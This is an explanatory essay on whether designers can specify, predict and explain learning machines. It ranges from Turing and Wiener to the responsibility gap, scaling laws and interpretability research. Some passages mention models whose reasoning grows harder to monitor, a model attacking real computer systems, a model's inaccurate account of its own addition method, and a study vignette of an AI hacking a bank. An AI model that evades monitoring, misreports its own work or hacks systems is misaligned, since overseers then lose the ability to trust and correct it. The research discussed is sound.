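Waymo's engineers had some warning about closures, whereas the waxed floor was a complete surprise to Cully's engineers. After similar incidents in May, Waymo paused freeway rides, made corrective changes and gradually resumed the rides from late July. The regulators say that the cars kept entering closures despite those changes, so the engineers had evidently not found a fix that worked on later closures. It isn't clear from the incidents whether the cars failed to recognise the closures or recognised them and responded badly.

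OpenAI's model made no progress on about nine in ten problems, but its work was still valuable because people could keep the successes and discard the rest. People can't discard a car's failures in the same way, so it has to handle nearly every road closure it meets. Regulators therefore need to know how it performs in closures specifically, which they could learn, for instance, from staged tests with different signs, cones and lighting.

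### Solving and understanding

Solved problems are easy to count, but 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, object to treating the count as the goal. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026), published on 11 September, they argue that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but say that solving them is only a proxy for the real aim, understanding.

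The idea is older than AI mathematics. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy for such understanding, because people rarely solved one without developing ideas that others could use. If a model produces hundreds of proofs in a day, people may not have time to absorb them.

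Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that if the relevant mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 of OpenAI's October papers, they could do many new things with them, some of practical value. He takes this as a reason to keep human understanding central, though he grants that people could leave the understanding to AI too.

The medallists' objection concerns what the solutions are worth, which varies from case to case. It doesn't weaken the evidence that models can solve unfamiliar problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems and was one of the nine mathematicians, gives "a moderated yes" to the question of whether the unit distance result taught people something. It showed that number theory has more to offer geometry than they had suspected, but it introduced no powerful new geometric tools.

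Mathematicians worked out why the Jacobian counterexample exists soon after the model found it, and Tao wrote his post to simplify their explanation. Whether anyone can explain how the model found it is a separate question. The counterexample is a map that is a disguised form of multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A cubic such as $(x-1)(x-2)(x-3)$ splits into a linear and a quadratic factor in three ways, so three different inputs give the same output. One step still looks like a miracle to Tao, who can confirm it by calculation but has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation.

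## The argument that learning machines escape their designers' understanding

Tao's reaction to the Jacobian counterexample suggests that people can check a solution without understanding it. Those who claim that people no longer understand the machines they build tend to conflate three problems that can each occur without the others. The designer may not have specified the solution, may be unable to predict what the machine will do, or may be unable to explain afterwards what it did.

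Suppose a program learns noughts and crosses by playing thousands of games and repeating the moves that led to wins. Its programmer never wrote a rule about blocking, but can still predict that the trained program will block an opponent who has two in a row, and can explain that it learned to do so because it kept losing games when it didn't.

Another program squares a four-digit number, keeps the middle four digits of the result, and repeats. From 1234 it goes to 5227 and then 3215, while from 1235 it goes to 5252 and then 5835. The programmer wrote every step and can account for every digit afterwards, but can't predict the result of twenty rounds without working through all twenty. Running a copy in advance would give the answer if the programmer knew the starting number. A robot gets its inputs from the world, so its designer often can't give them to a copy ahead of time.

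A programmer can also know how a program works and predict its output without being able to explain why it gives the right answer. One who copies a published formula for the date of Easter into a calendar knows each step and can work out any year's date in advance, but may not know why the formula works.

Learning machines differ in whether their designers specified their behavior, can predict it, and can explain it. Nobody specified or predicted the six-legged robot's limp, but the record of its trials shows why it settled on that gait. People could easily predict the CoinRun agent's behavior after watching it run past a few coins, but they needed further experiments to explain it. Designers of a large neural network may not have specified its behavior or be able to predict it, and they may be unable to explain it without evidence from inside the model.

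### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

In the 1840s, Ada Lovelace wrote notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. Turing (1950) quotes her as saying that the engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Her remark is about specifying the engine's operations, and she didn't think its users would know the results in advance. She points out in her notes that the engine can work out a formula nobody has worked out before, provided someone knows the series of operations.

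Turing partly defends Lovelace. He thinks she was saying only that she had seen no evidence of a machine that could originate anything, not that no machine ever could. He adds that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any digital machine that does have this ability.

Turing is less patient with a later version of the objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. Machines often surprise him, he says, mostly because he is careless in working out what they will do. He thinks the objection wrongly assumes that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. He also wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that took one sixteen-figure number and returned another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the result for a number they hadn't tried.

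Turing proposes building a simple "child machine" and educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. He expects that its teacher will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going ...", whereas people who use a computer for calculation try to keep a clear picture of its state at every moment. Schoolteachers have similarly limited knowledge of what goes on inside their pupils. But Turing says the machine's teacher may still be able to predict its behaviour to some extent, so his point is narrower than the claim that learning machines escape understanding altogether.

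Turing also asks how learning can change a machine's rules if those rules describe how it will react whatever its history. He answers that those rules stay the same, and that learning changes lesser rules which hold only for a time. He compares this to the Constitution of the United States, presumably because it stays in force while the laws made under it change. The puzzle now arises in practice with frozen language models, whose weights are like the constitution. The approach a model has developed for a particular game is like an ordinary law, and an engineer can have a complete list of the weights without knowing what that approach is.

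### Wiener and Samuel

Ten years later Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), attacked the idea that nothing comes out of a machine that people haven't put in. His evidence in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) was a checkers program developed at IBM. People chose the features it used to score possible moves, such as the value and mobility of the pieces, but the program set how much each one counted. From time to time it stopped playing and worked out which weighting would best have separated the games it won from those it lost or drew. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat the person who had programmed it, although it remained clumsy in the endgame because it used the same strategy throughout.

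Wiener conceded that people may eventually be able to understand the behaviour of any machine they can build, but he worried that they might understand it too late for the knowledge to be useful. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. If people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, Wiener wrote, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

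Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, replied in the journal *Science* that September. In the central passage, quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he says that a machine "does not possess a will" and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary intentions that follow from these by rules the programmer specified. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Commenting on an earlier paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's later fears largely unjustified and accused those who shared them of "flaying the computer for man's failings".

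Samuel and Wiener disagreed less than they seemed to. Samuel hadn't specified the weights his program learned, but he had chosen its aim of winning at checkers. Wiener's bottle factory doesn't need a will of its own to be dangerous, since it does exactly what its owner asked. Samuel's reply therefore doesn't rule out the danger Wiener described.

The CoinRun agent's habit of running right is harder for Samuel to explain. If that habit counts as a subsidiary intention simply because people wrote the training rule that produced it, Samuel's claim is true of every trained machine and gives their designers no reassurance. If it doesn't count, the claim is false, because the agent has an aim that nobody gave it. Samuel's program was less prone to this kind of failure because people had written its objective into it directly.

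### The responsibility gap

Wiener worried that people might not be able to stop a machine in time. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias asks who is responsible when they can't. Traditionally, he argues, a machine's operating manual transfers control from the maker to the operator. Someone who burns down a house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars vehicle into a hole during a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, nobody is at fault, and society accepts the loss as an accident and shares the cost.

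Matthias thinks that learning machines will make such cases much more common. One of his examples is a lift that keeps adapting to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The maker can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Nor was the delay a simple defect, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. The argument can be set out in four steps:

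1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had suitable control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently.
2. When a machine learns in use, neither its maker nor its operator has such control over its particular actions.
3. The machine isn't responsible either.
4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for those actions.

Matthias's own summary leaves out the third step, but the conclusion needs it.

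### Responsibility for deploying the machine

The first premise doesn't specify what people must control. Someone who drops bricks off a roof without looking can't predict whom they will hit, but can choose not to drop them. Similarly, a maker who can't predict a machine's actions can still decide whether to sell it. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) mentions the option of holding users accountable for deciding to use an algorithm. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) compares this to negligent hiring, for which employers can be liable when an employee harms someone, even if they didn't foresee the particular act.

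Makers can also often predict how many failures will occur even when they can't predict each one. If a company sells 10,000 learning lifts, and trials show that each one strands somebody about once a year, the company can expect about 27 strandings a day. It has chosen to accept that number, even though it doesn't know who the passengers will be. This argument is weaker when the lifts meet conditions that the trials didn't cover, because underspecified training can produce lifts that perform equally well in the trials but very differently elsewhere. But a company that sells a machine for conditions in which it can't estimate the failure rate has chosen to take that risk.

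Matthias partly anticipates this reply. In a footnote he allows that the maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers, but he calls this "a different point" and says that no safer system may have been available. He is right that blame for careless selling is different from blame for the executive's missed meeting. Perhaps nobody is to blame for the meeting, but only if everyone took proper care, which for the maker means testing the lift thoroughly, warning the buyers and having good reason to think it worth the risk. That case is like the one of the technician and the Mars vehicle, and Matthias himself mentions insurance and taxation as ways of sharing such costs.

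*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, denies that autonomous systems necessarily create a responsibility gap and argues that unpredictability increases a developer's duties. Because developers often can't tell exactly what a system will decide, they have to think harder than other designers about what could go wrong. Someone who neglects such a duty can appropriately be blamed.

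### Whether learning removes control

The second premise applies better to machines that keep learning in use than to frozen ones. The maker of a frozen model can at least test the exact version it sells, although the model's behaviour can still change during a task through in-context learning.

A more general problem with the premise is that people can control a machine without being able to predict each of its actions. The lift's maker could have added a fixed rule that sends a car to anyone who has waited five minutes, regardless of the learned policy. Another of Matthias's examples, a system that looks for lung cancer in microscope images, also counts against the premise. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. Matthias concludes that the programmer can't justly be held responsible for a false alarm. But suppose one setting gives false alarms for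 5% of healthy patients and misses 4% of cancers, while another gives false alarms for 20% and misses 1%. For 900 healthy patients and 100 with cancer, the first would produce 45 false alarms and 4 missed cancers, and the second 180 false alarms and 1 missed cancer. The programmer can't predict which patients the system will get wrong, but does control how many errors of each kind to expect. The choice of setting may well be justified, in which case the programmer can answer for it.

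*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) restates the gap for current AI agents, saying that users, developers and deployers all lack complete control of what an agent does. That is true, but the first premise requires only suitable control. Dog owners don't completely control their dogs, and we still expect them to use a lead. Chan and colleagues agree with Matthias that developers don't fully control learning systems, and they use the word "agency" partly to emphasise this, but they insist that calling a system an agent doesn't shift any moral responsibility onto it.

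In *Can artificial agents act?*, Striano is more sympathetic to the makers. He argues that holding them responsible for whatever a trained system later does would be like holding his parents or schoolteachers responsible for his article. The comparison favours makers less than it seems to, since parents stop being responsible for a child largely because the child grows up and becomes responsible instead. If a machine can't take over responsibility, its maker is more like the parent of a toddler. Companies also have more control than parents, because they can test, recall and switch off their products.

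### Whether the machine can be responsible

The comparison with parents therefore depends on the third premise. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* supports that premise for today's machines. Holding someone responsible makes sense only if praise and blame can affect them physically or mentally, and the chapter argues that existing machines can't be affected in either way. It leaves open whether future machines could be. The capacity to feel pain wouldn't be enough, since dogs have it and nobody holds a dog morally responsible for a broken vase.

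*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests that society will need ways to hold AI systems with no human operator accountable, or some entity associated with them, such as an owner if one can be found. Blaming the person who deployed the machine helps least in these cases, but someone may still be responsible even if nobody knows who. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* compares this to stepping in chewing gum on the pavement, where the culprit exists but is long gone. Somebody usually started an ownerless AI too, though knowing this may not help a person it has harmed.

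*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) uses "fatalists" for those who think the gap can't be closed and "deflationists" for those who think existing institutions can cope with it. The deflationists seem right about products with a known maker and a measured failure rate. The fatalists have a better case where the owner is untraceable, or where a careful maker could not have foreseen the harm.

### Surprise as evidence of agency

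A machine can surprise its maker without having aims of its own. One example is a double pendulum, in which one rod hangs from the end of another. Suppose that any error in measuring its starting position doubles every half second. An error of a thousandth of a degree then grows to about 33 degrees in seven and a half seconds. The maker may know the laws of its motion perfectly and still be unable to predict which way the lower rod will swing, even though the pendulum has no goal. Turing's number program was just as hard to predict from the outside, and it had no goal either.

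A machine can also adapt to obstacles without surprising its programmer. If a program plays noughts and crosses by examining every possible continuation, its programmer can list in advance the move it will make in every position, yet the program still looks for another way to win when its opponent blocks a line. Surprise also depends on the observer. A robot that surprises a visitor may be entirely predictable to an engineer who has studied it for a year. If surprise made the robot an agent, it would gradually stop being one as the engineer learned more about it.

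Surprise is more informative when an observer can predict the result but not how the machine will reach it. Samuel might not have guessed his program's next move, but after enough training he could expect to lose. Even this pattern can mislead, because friction eventually brings the pendulum to rest pointing straight down, by a route that nobody can predict. If someone puts a peg in its way, however, the pendulum comes to rest against the peg, whereas the six-legged robot tries another gait when one fails. The important question, which *Discovering Agents* addresses, is how the system responds when an action stops working. Once someone has tested that, surprise adds little evidence about whether the system is an agent.

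Of the three things a designer may lack, specification is the most closely linked to agency. Chan and colleagues list four characteristics that tend to make a system more of an agent. One is that it can reach a goal without concrete instructions on how to do so. The others are that it affects the world without a person in between, acts as if it had been designed for a measurable objective, and plans over long periods. None of the four requires the system to surprise anyone. Chan and colleagues also describe many factory robots as highly autonomous but without agency, because their actions affect only the product they are making.

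### How people assign causes and blame

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested how ordinary people's judgments of an AI change with how autonomous it is described to be. About 160 people from Britain and the United States each read one of three versions of a story in which an AI hacks into bank accounts. In the low-autonomy version, a user tells the AI to make money by breaking into the accounts. In the medium version, he asks it only to "generate money quickly", and it decides on the hacking itself. In the high version, he mentions that he wants to fund a political campaign, and the AI concludes that money would increase its own influence and decides to hack the bank. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 0 to 100.

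| Autonomy of the AI | AI as cause | User as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: user sets goal and means | 62.2 | 82.0 | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| Medium: AI chooses means | 79.5 | 50.9 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| High: AI chooses goal and means | 78.1 | 48.0 | 73.2 | 49.4 |

The ratings changed greatly when the AI chose the means, but hardly at all when it also chose the goal. With just over 50 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Still, philosophers who think that an agent's goals must be its own might have expected the choice of goal to matter most. However, the participants judged cause and blame, not whether the AI was an agent.

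Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that an AI asked a person for money and the person decided to hack the bank. Participants rated the person about 92 as a cause and the AI less than 30. In the original medium version, the AI made the same decision as this person and was rated 79.5. People apparently treat a decision as more fully the decider's own when the decider is human.

In another experiment, the story included the AI's developer, who had either ignored worrying results from security tests or never run the tests. Participants gave the developer a large share of the causal responsibility in both cases. Adding the developer lowered their ratings of the user but barely changed those of the AI. A final experiment divided the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. In the medium version, the user's score as a cause fell from 50.9 to 25.0,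 although his actions were the same. Describing a machine as separate parts can therefore affect how much responsibility people assign to its user.

Carro and Lagnado say their results contradict the responsibility gap, because people continue to hold humans responsible. That conclusion doesn't follow, because Matthias's claim is about whom we can justly hold responsible, and the experiments measure only whom people actually blame. The heavy blame people placed on the AI even fits the gap quite well. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* describes the supposed gap as an urge to punish that has no suitable target, and an AI that blame can't affect isn't a suitable target.

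The results may also depend on the story. Carro and Lagnado used only one, and they report that earlier research is mixed. People blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers in some studies, but in a study set in agriculture they blamed a robot less than a person for the same decision. The developers in Carro and Lagnado's story had also been plainly careless, so the story doesn't test Matthias's hardest case. A version in which the developers had tested the system thoroughly and warned its users would show whether people still blame developers whose only possible fault is releasing something unpredictable.

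## What designers can predict and explain in practice

Before developers train a large language model, they can forecast quite well how accurately it will predict text on average. They are much worse at forecasting which problems it will solve. Researchers have fully explained how a trained network reaches its solutions only for very small networks.

### Forecasting the average error

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict each token of a text from the tokens before it. Its loss on a text of $T$ tokens is

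$$L=-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to $x_t$, the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 0.4 would have a loss of 0.92. At a probability of 0.5, the loss would be 0.69. Researchers also call this quantity log-perplexity.

A scaling law describes how loss falls as developers increase the computing power, data or number of weights. One common form is

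$$L(C)=L_\infty+aC^{-b}$$

where $C$ is the computing power used in training, $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power, and $a$ and $b$ are positive numbers that developers estimate from small models. Suppose three small models, each trained with ten times the computing power of the one before, have losses of 1.00, 0.90 and 0.82. The second drop is four fifths of the first. If that pattern continues, the next drop will be 0.064 and the next model's loss will be 0.756. OpenAI did something similar for GPT-4. In its 2023 technical report, it said it had accurately predicted the finished model's loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power.

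This kind of forecast assumes that developers train the large model in much the same way as the small ones. Better data or a better training method can change $a$ and $b$, and the law can't predict when researchers will find either.

### From average error to particular abilities

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could forecast it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On many benchmarks, scores stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes, then rose abruptly. But loss fell smoothly as models grew, as Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) note in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*.

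Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose each problem has a ten-digit answer and earns credit only if every digit is right. If errors are independent, a model that gets 60% of digits right will solve 0.6% of the problems. At 80% it will solve 11%, and at 95%, 60%. The score seems to jump, although accuracy per digit rose steadily.

Schaeffer's argument explains many of the jumps, and someone who had tracked single digits could have forecast this one. But a forecaster has to know in advance which smaller skill to track, which is difficult for an ability that no model has shown yet. OpenAI had mixed results when forecasting GPT-4's abilities. It successfully forecast how often the model would solve a set of programming problems. On another test, in which models judge whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out, larger models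 had been doing worse, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

The dispute concerned models that got most of their ability from pretraining. Developers now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, whose effects pretraining loss doesn't measure. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), although he considers loss a good predictor of a model's strength straight after pretraining. Models with similar pretraining loss can differ greatly in capability. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

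Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates the size of this effect for reasoning models with public weights. Among models with the same loss, capability scores rose about half as fast over time as those of the best public-weight reasoning models. The estimate is quite uncertain, ranging from 35% to 75% of the best models' rate, and Ivanov doesn't know whether the result holds for commercial models.

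### Loss starts to fall faster

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the figures. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

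overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives some of the figures. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. At the earlier rate, that improvement would have taken nearly seven years. At the later rate, it would take less than one.

The acceleration doesn't refute standard scaling laws, because they relate loss to computing power, not time. The laws would suggest a slowdown if computing power grew at a steady rate, since each tenfold increase in the example with three small models brought a smaller drop in loss. But loss can fall faster if a developer suddenly uses much more computing power or finds a better way to train.

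In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep part of the curve is partly catch-up, and extrapolating from it would be a mistake. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim to have proved it.

The measurements could also mislead. Suppose a model's token losses on a passage add up to 90. The average loss per token is 0.90 if the software splits the passage into 100 tokens, but 1.00 if it splits it into 90. OpenAI changed how it splits text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If its figures don't correct for this, they may understate the progress made before 2026 and exaggerate the later acceleration. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord also suspects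 that the shape of the curve is an artefact. The blogger doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its set of test code is small.

Even with a perfect forecast of loss, designers could have predicted little about which unfamiliar problems a model could solve. The same blog quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI now expects further "transformative capabilities" at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70. At the recent rate, loss could fall from 0.76 to 0.69 in five or six months. But OpenAI's forecast of capabilities is too vague to help a developer decide which dangerous abilities to test for, because it would fit many different outcomes.

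### A network that adds on a clock face

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes modern AI as mostly harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. He calls this process simpler but less interpretable than designing software piece by piece. However, researchers can sometimes work out what training has produced. Nanda and colleagues did so for a small transformer that adds two numbers and subtracts 113 if the total is 113 or more, so that 100 plus 50 is 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

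Nobody told the network how to add. It learned to represent each number as an angle, much as a clock's hand does, and to add two numbers by adding their angles. It does this on five clock faces at once. On face $k$, moving from one number to the next turns the hand by $k$ steps of 1/113 of a circle. The network stores each angle as a sine and a cosine and combines them with a rule from school trigonometry:

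$$\cos(w_k(a+b))=\cos(w_ka)\cos(w_kb)-\sin(w_ka)\sin(w_kb),\qquad w_k=\frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

It then gives every possible answer $c$ a score, which is approximately

$$\text{score}(c)=\sum_{k}\alpha_k\cos\bigl(w_k(a+b-c)\bigr),\qquad k\in\{14,35,41,42,52\}$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the strength of each wave. The answer with the highest score wins. Suppose all five strengths are 1. For the right answer, every cosine is 1 and the score is 5. An answer that is too small by 1 scores about −2.

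The network needs several waves because a single one can't clearly separate the right answer from some of the wrong ones. With $k=52$ alone, an answer that is off by 13 scores 0.99, almost the same as the right one, because 13 moves of 52 steps bring the hand nearly back to where it started. Some of the other four waves score this answer much lower, so its total across all five is only about 1.5.

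Nanda and colleagues altered the network to test whether it uses the waves found in its weights. Removing any of the five waves from the output made its predictions considerably worse, while removing everything except those waves reduced the loss by 70%. When they replaced 433 of the 512 units in one layer with simple formulas built from the waves, the loss rose by only 3% and accuracy didn't change.

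Knowing the method also let the researchers explain a sudden jump in the network's ability. Early in training, the network memorised its examples and did badly on new pairs. Its accuracy on new pairs rose sharply only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. The researchers measured how well the network would do with the five waves alone and found that it had been building the new method gradually since about pass 1,400. The jump came when training, which penalised large weights, removed the memorised answers.

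Their measure worked only because they had already analyzed the finished network and knew which waves to look for. They say they can't predict when such a jump will happen. A later paper, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), explains how training produces the waves from random starting weights. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that changing the training settings can lead to quite different methods, so an explanation of one network may not fit another that does the same task.

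This explanation shows why the network gets unseen pairs right. An equally complete one for an unfamiliar problem would be extremely valuable, because it would justify confidence in cases that nobody had tested. Here the researchers could simply test every pair. Models in practical use have far too many possible inputs for that, but they are also far too large to analyze this way. The analysis took a great deal of manual work even for one layer and one kind of sum.

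### A model's own account of how it adds

A language model can describe its method in words, and this would save researchers a lot of work if the description were reliable. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) checked one such description against the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They used circuit tracing, which follows how groups of active features inside a model affect one another and the model's output.

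When the model adds 36 and 59, one set of features estimates the sum, while another computes its last digit. The second set works like a lookup table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. If the estimate is about 92, the nearest number ending in 5 is 95, the correct sum. But when someone asks the model how it got the answer, it describes the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

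The model isn't necessarily lying when it describes a method it didn't use. It learned to explain addition from people's written explanations but had to develop its own way of adding, so there was no particular reason for the two to match. A correct answer wouldn't show which method was used, and a wrong one might not either, because a bad estimate and a forgotten carry could both give 85.

The difference between the model's account of how it adds and the method it actually uses could matter for unfamiliar sums. Carrying works for numbers of any length, so someone who believed the account might expect the model to be able to add two 30-digit numbers. A rough estimate and a table of last digits give no reason to expect that. The same caution applies to Astra's symbolic notes in the ARC-AGI games.

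One sum is limited evidence about a model's explanations in general. When a model writes out its working before it answers, the answer may depend on that working, so that changing the working would change the answer. Still, the example shows that a correct answer and a sensible explanation don't establish how a model solved a problem. Anthropic said in its summary of the research that its developers don't understand how models do most of what they do.

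### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Researchers can also leave the network intact and test whether what it has learned helps it with a new task. For *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated records of planets orbiting suns. The transformer predicted orbits in solar systems it hadn't seen with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

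Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits very accurately, but it took Isaac Newton to explain them with a law that applies to much else. Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them, and $G$ is a constant. Vafa and colleagues gave the model some further training to predict this force, then used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. In one, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance at all. When they applied the same procedure to a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, they recovered the right law every time.

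They also tested models trained on the board game Othello. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, and a model that has learned to keep track of the board should treat such sequences alike when it learns something new about them. The researchers gave positions random labels, trained the model on a few, and checked how it labelled the rest. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical positions alike, where 1 is perfect, while one that had not been trained on the game scored 0.71. The trained transformer was also worse at telling different positions apart, scoring 0.62 compared with 0.84 for the untrained one.

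Yet about 90% of the moves these models rated most likely were legal. Vafa and colleagues think the models track just enough of the board to work out which moves are legal. When they trained a model to draw the full board, it often got pieces wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged.

The most serious objection to the orbit test is that it requires a model to predict forces, which orbits barely reveal. When a sun is far heavier than its planets, a planet's mass has almost no effect on its path, so even Newton could have calculated the planet's acceleration from its orbit but not the force on it. The comparison model was given the masses, which makes its success less impressive. But this objection doesn't fully explain the tested model's poor results. For our own solar system, the researchers showed that model 1% of the true forces. Someone who knew Newton's law could have used these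 to calculate each planet's mass, but the model still predicted the remaining forces poorly.

The strange formulas may also exaggerate the model's errors. A program that searches for a formula will return one even when the predictions are only somewhat wrong, and small errors can produce a very different formula. The program's success with accurate predictions doesn't show how well it works with less accurate ones.

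A more general objection is that the test measures only the knowledge a model readily uses on a new task, and the model may contain more. Other researchers have read the Othello board from a network's internal activity. Vafa and colleagues answer that a network can contain information without using it. Their scores do seem to measure something useful, since models with higher scores also did better at new tasks such as judging which player had more pieces.

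The orbit experiment by Vafa and colleagues shows that near-perfect prediction isn't enough to establish that a model has found the underlying rule. The model's failure doesn't show that larger models can't learn physical laws, because it was small and had trained only on orbits. Vafa and colleagues cite another network that did recover Newton's law of gravity, after its designers had built his laws of motion into it. Their test could show whether a solution to an unfamiliar problem rests on knowledge that carries over to related tasks. But a researcher has to know the right rule beforehand to run the test, which is possible for an ARC-AGI game but often not for an open problem.

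### Reading internal activity as text

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team hoped to do for large models what Nanda and colleagues had done for a small one. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December 2026, explains that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult and that the team now favours work likely to help with safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team, which includes Nanda, had made a similar change a year earlier, which Smith describes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

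One reason for the change is that models' written reasoning is becoming a less dependable guide. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that investigators need to know what a model was representing internally when it did something it shouldn't have, such as attacking real computer systems.

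Translating internal activity into text is proving easier. One tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how activity in a middle layer tends to affect the model's later output, and uses this to list the concepts the layer represents. The estimate is an average over many positions in many texts, and some positions add mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that sorts the activity into groups, makes a separate estimate for each, and largely ignores the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, this version found the intermediate results in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. They describe the work as preliminary.

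Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its deployed models, but Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The tools can miss a concept that matters or list one that doesn't affect the model's decision.

Suppose researchers used such a tool to study how Claude found the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. They might find that the model represented "cubic" and "three factors" before it wrote down any formula. This would suggest that it already had the idea underlying the map, factoring a cubic. To check, they could suppress those concepts and run the model again. If it then failed repeatedly, the idea probably mattered. Success would be harder to interpret, because another part of the network might have compensated. *The Hydra Effect* found such compensation when researchers disabled a layer. Neither result would explain why the model tried this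 idea instead of another.

Mathematicians can trust the counterexample without that explanation, but nobody can check a driverless car's decision before the car acts on it. If a similar tool worked on the network in Waymo's cars, even a rough reading of the network's activity might help show whether the cars had recognised the freeway closure, and so what kind of repair they needed.
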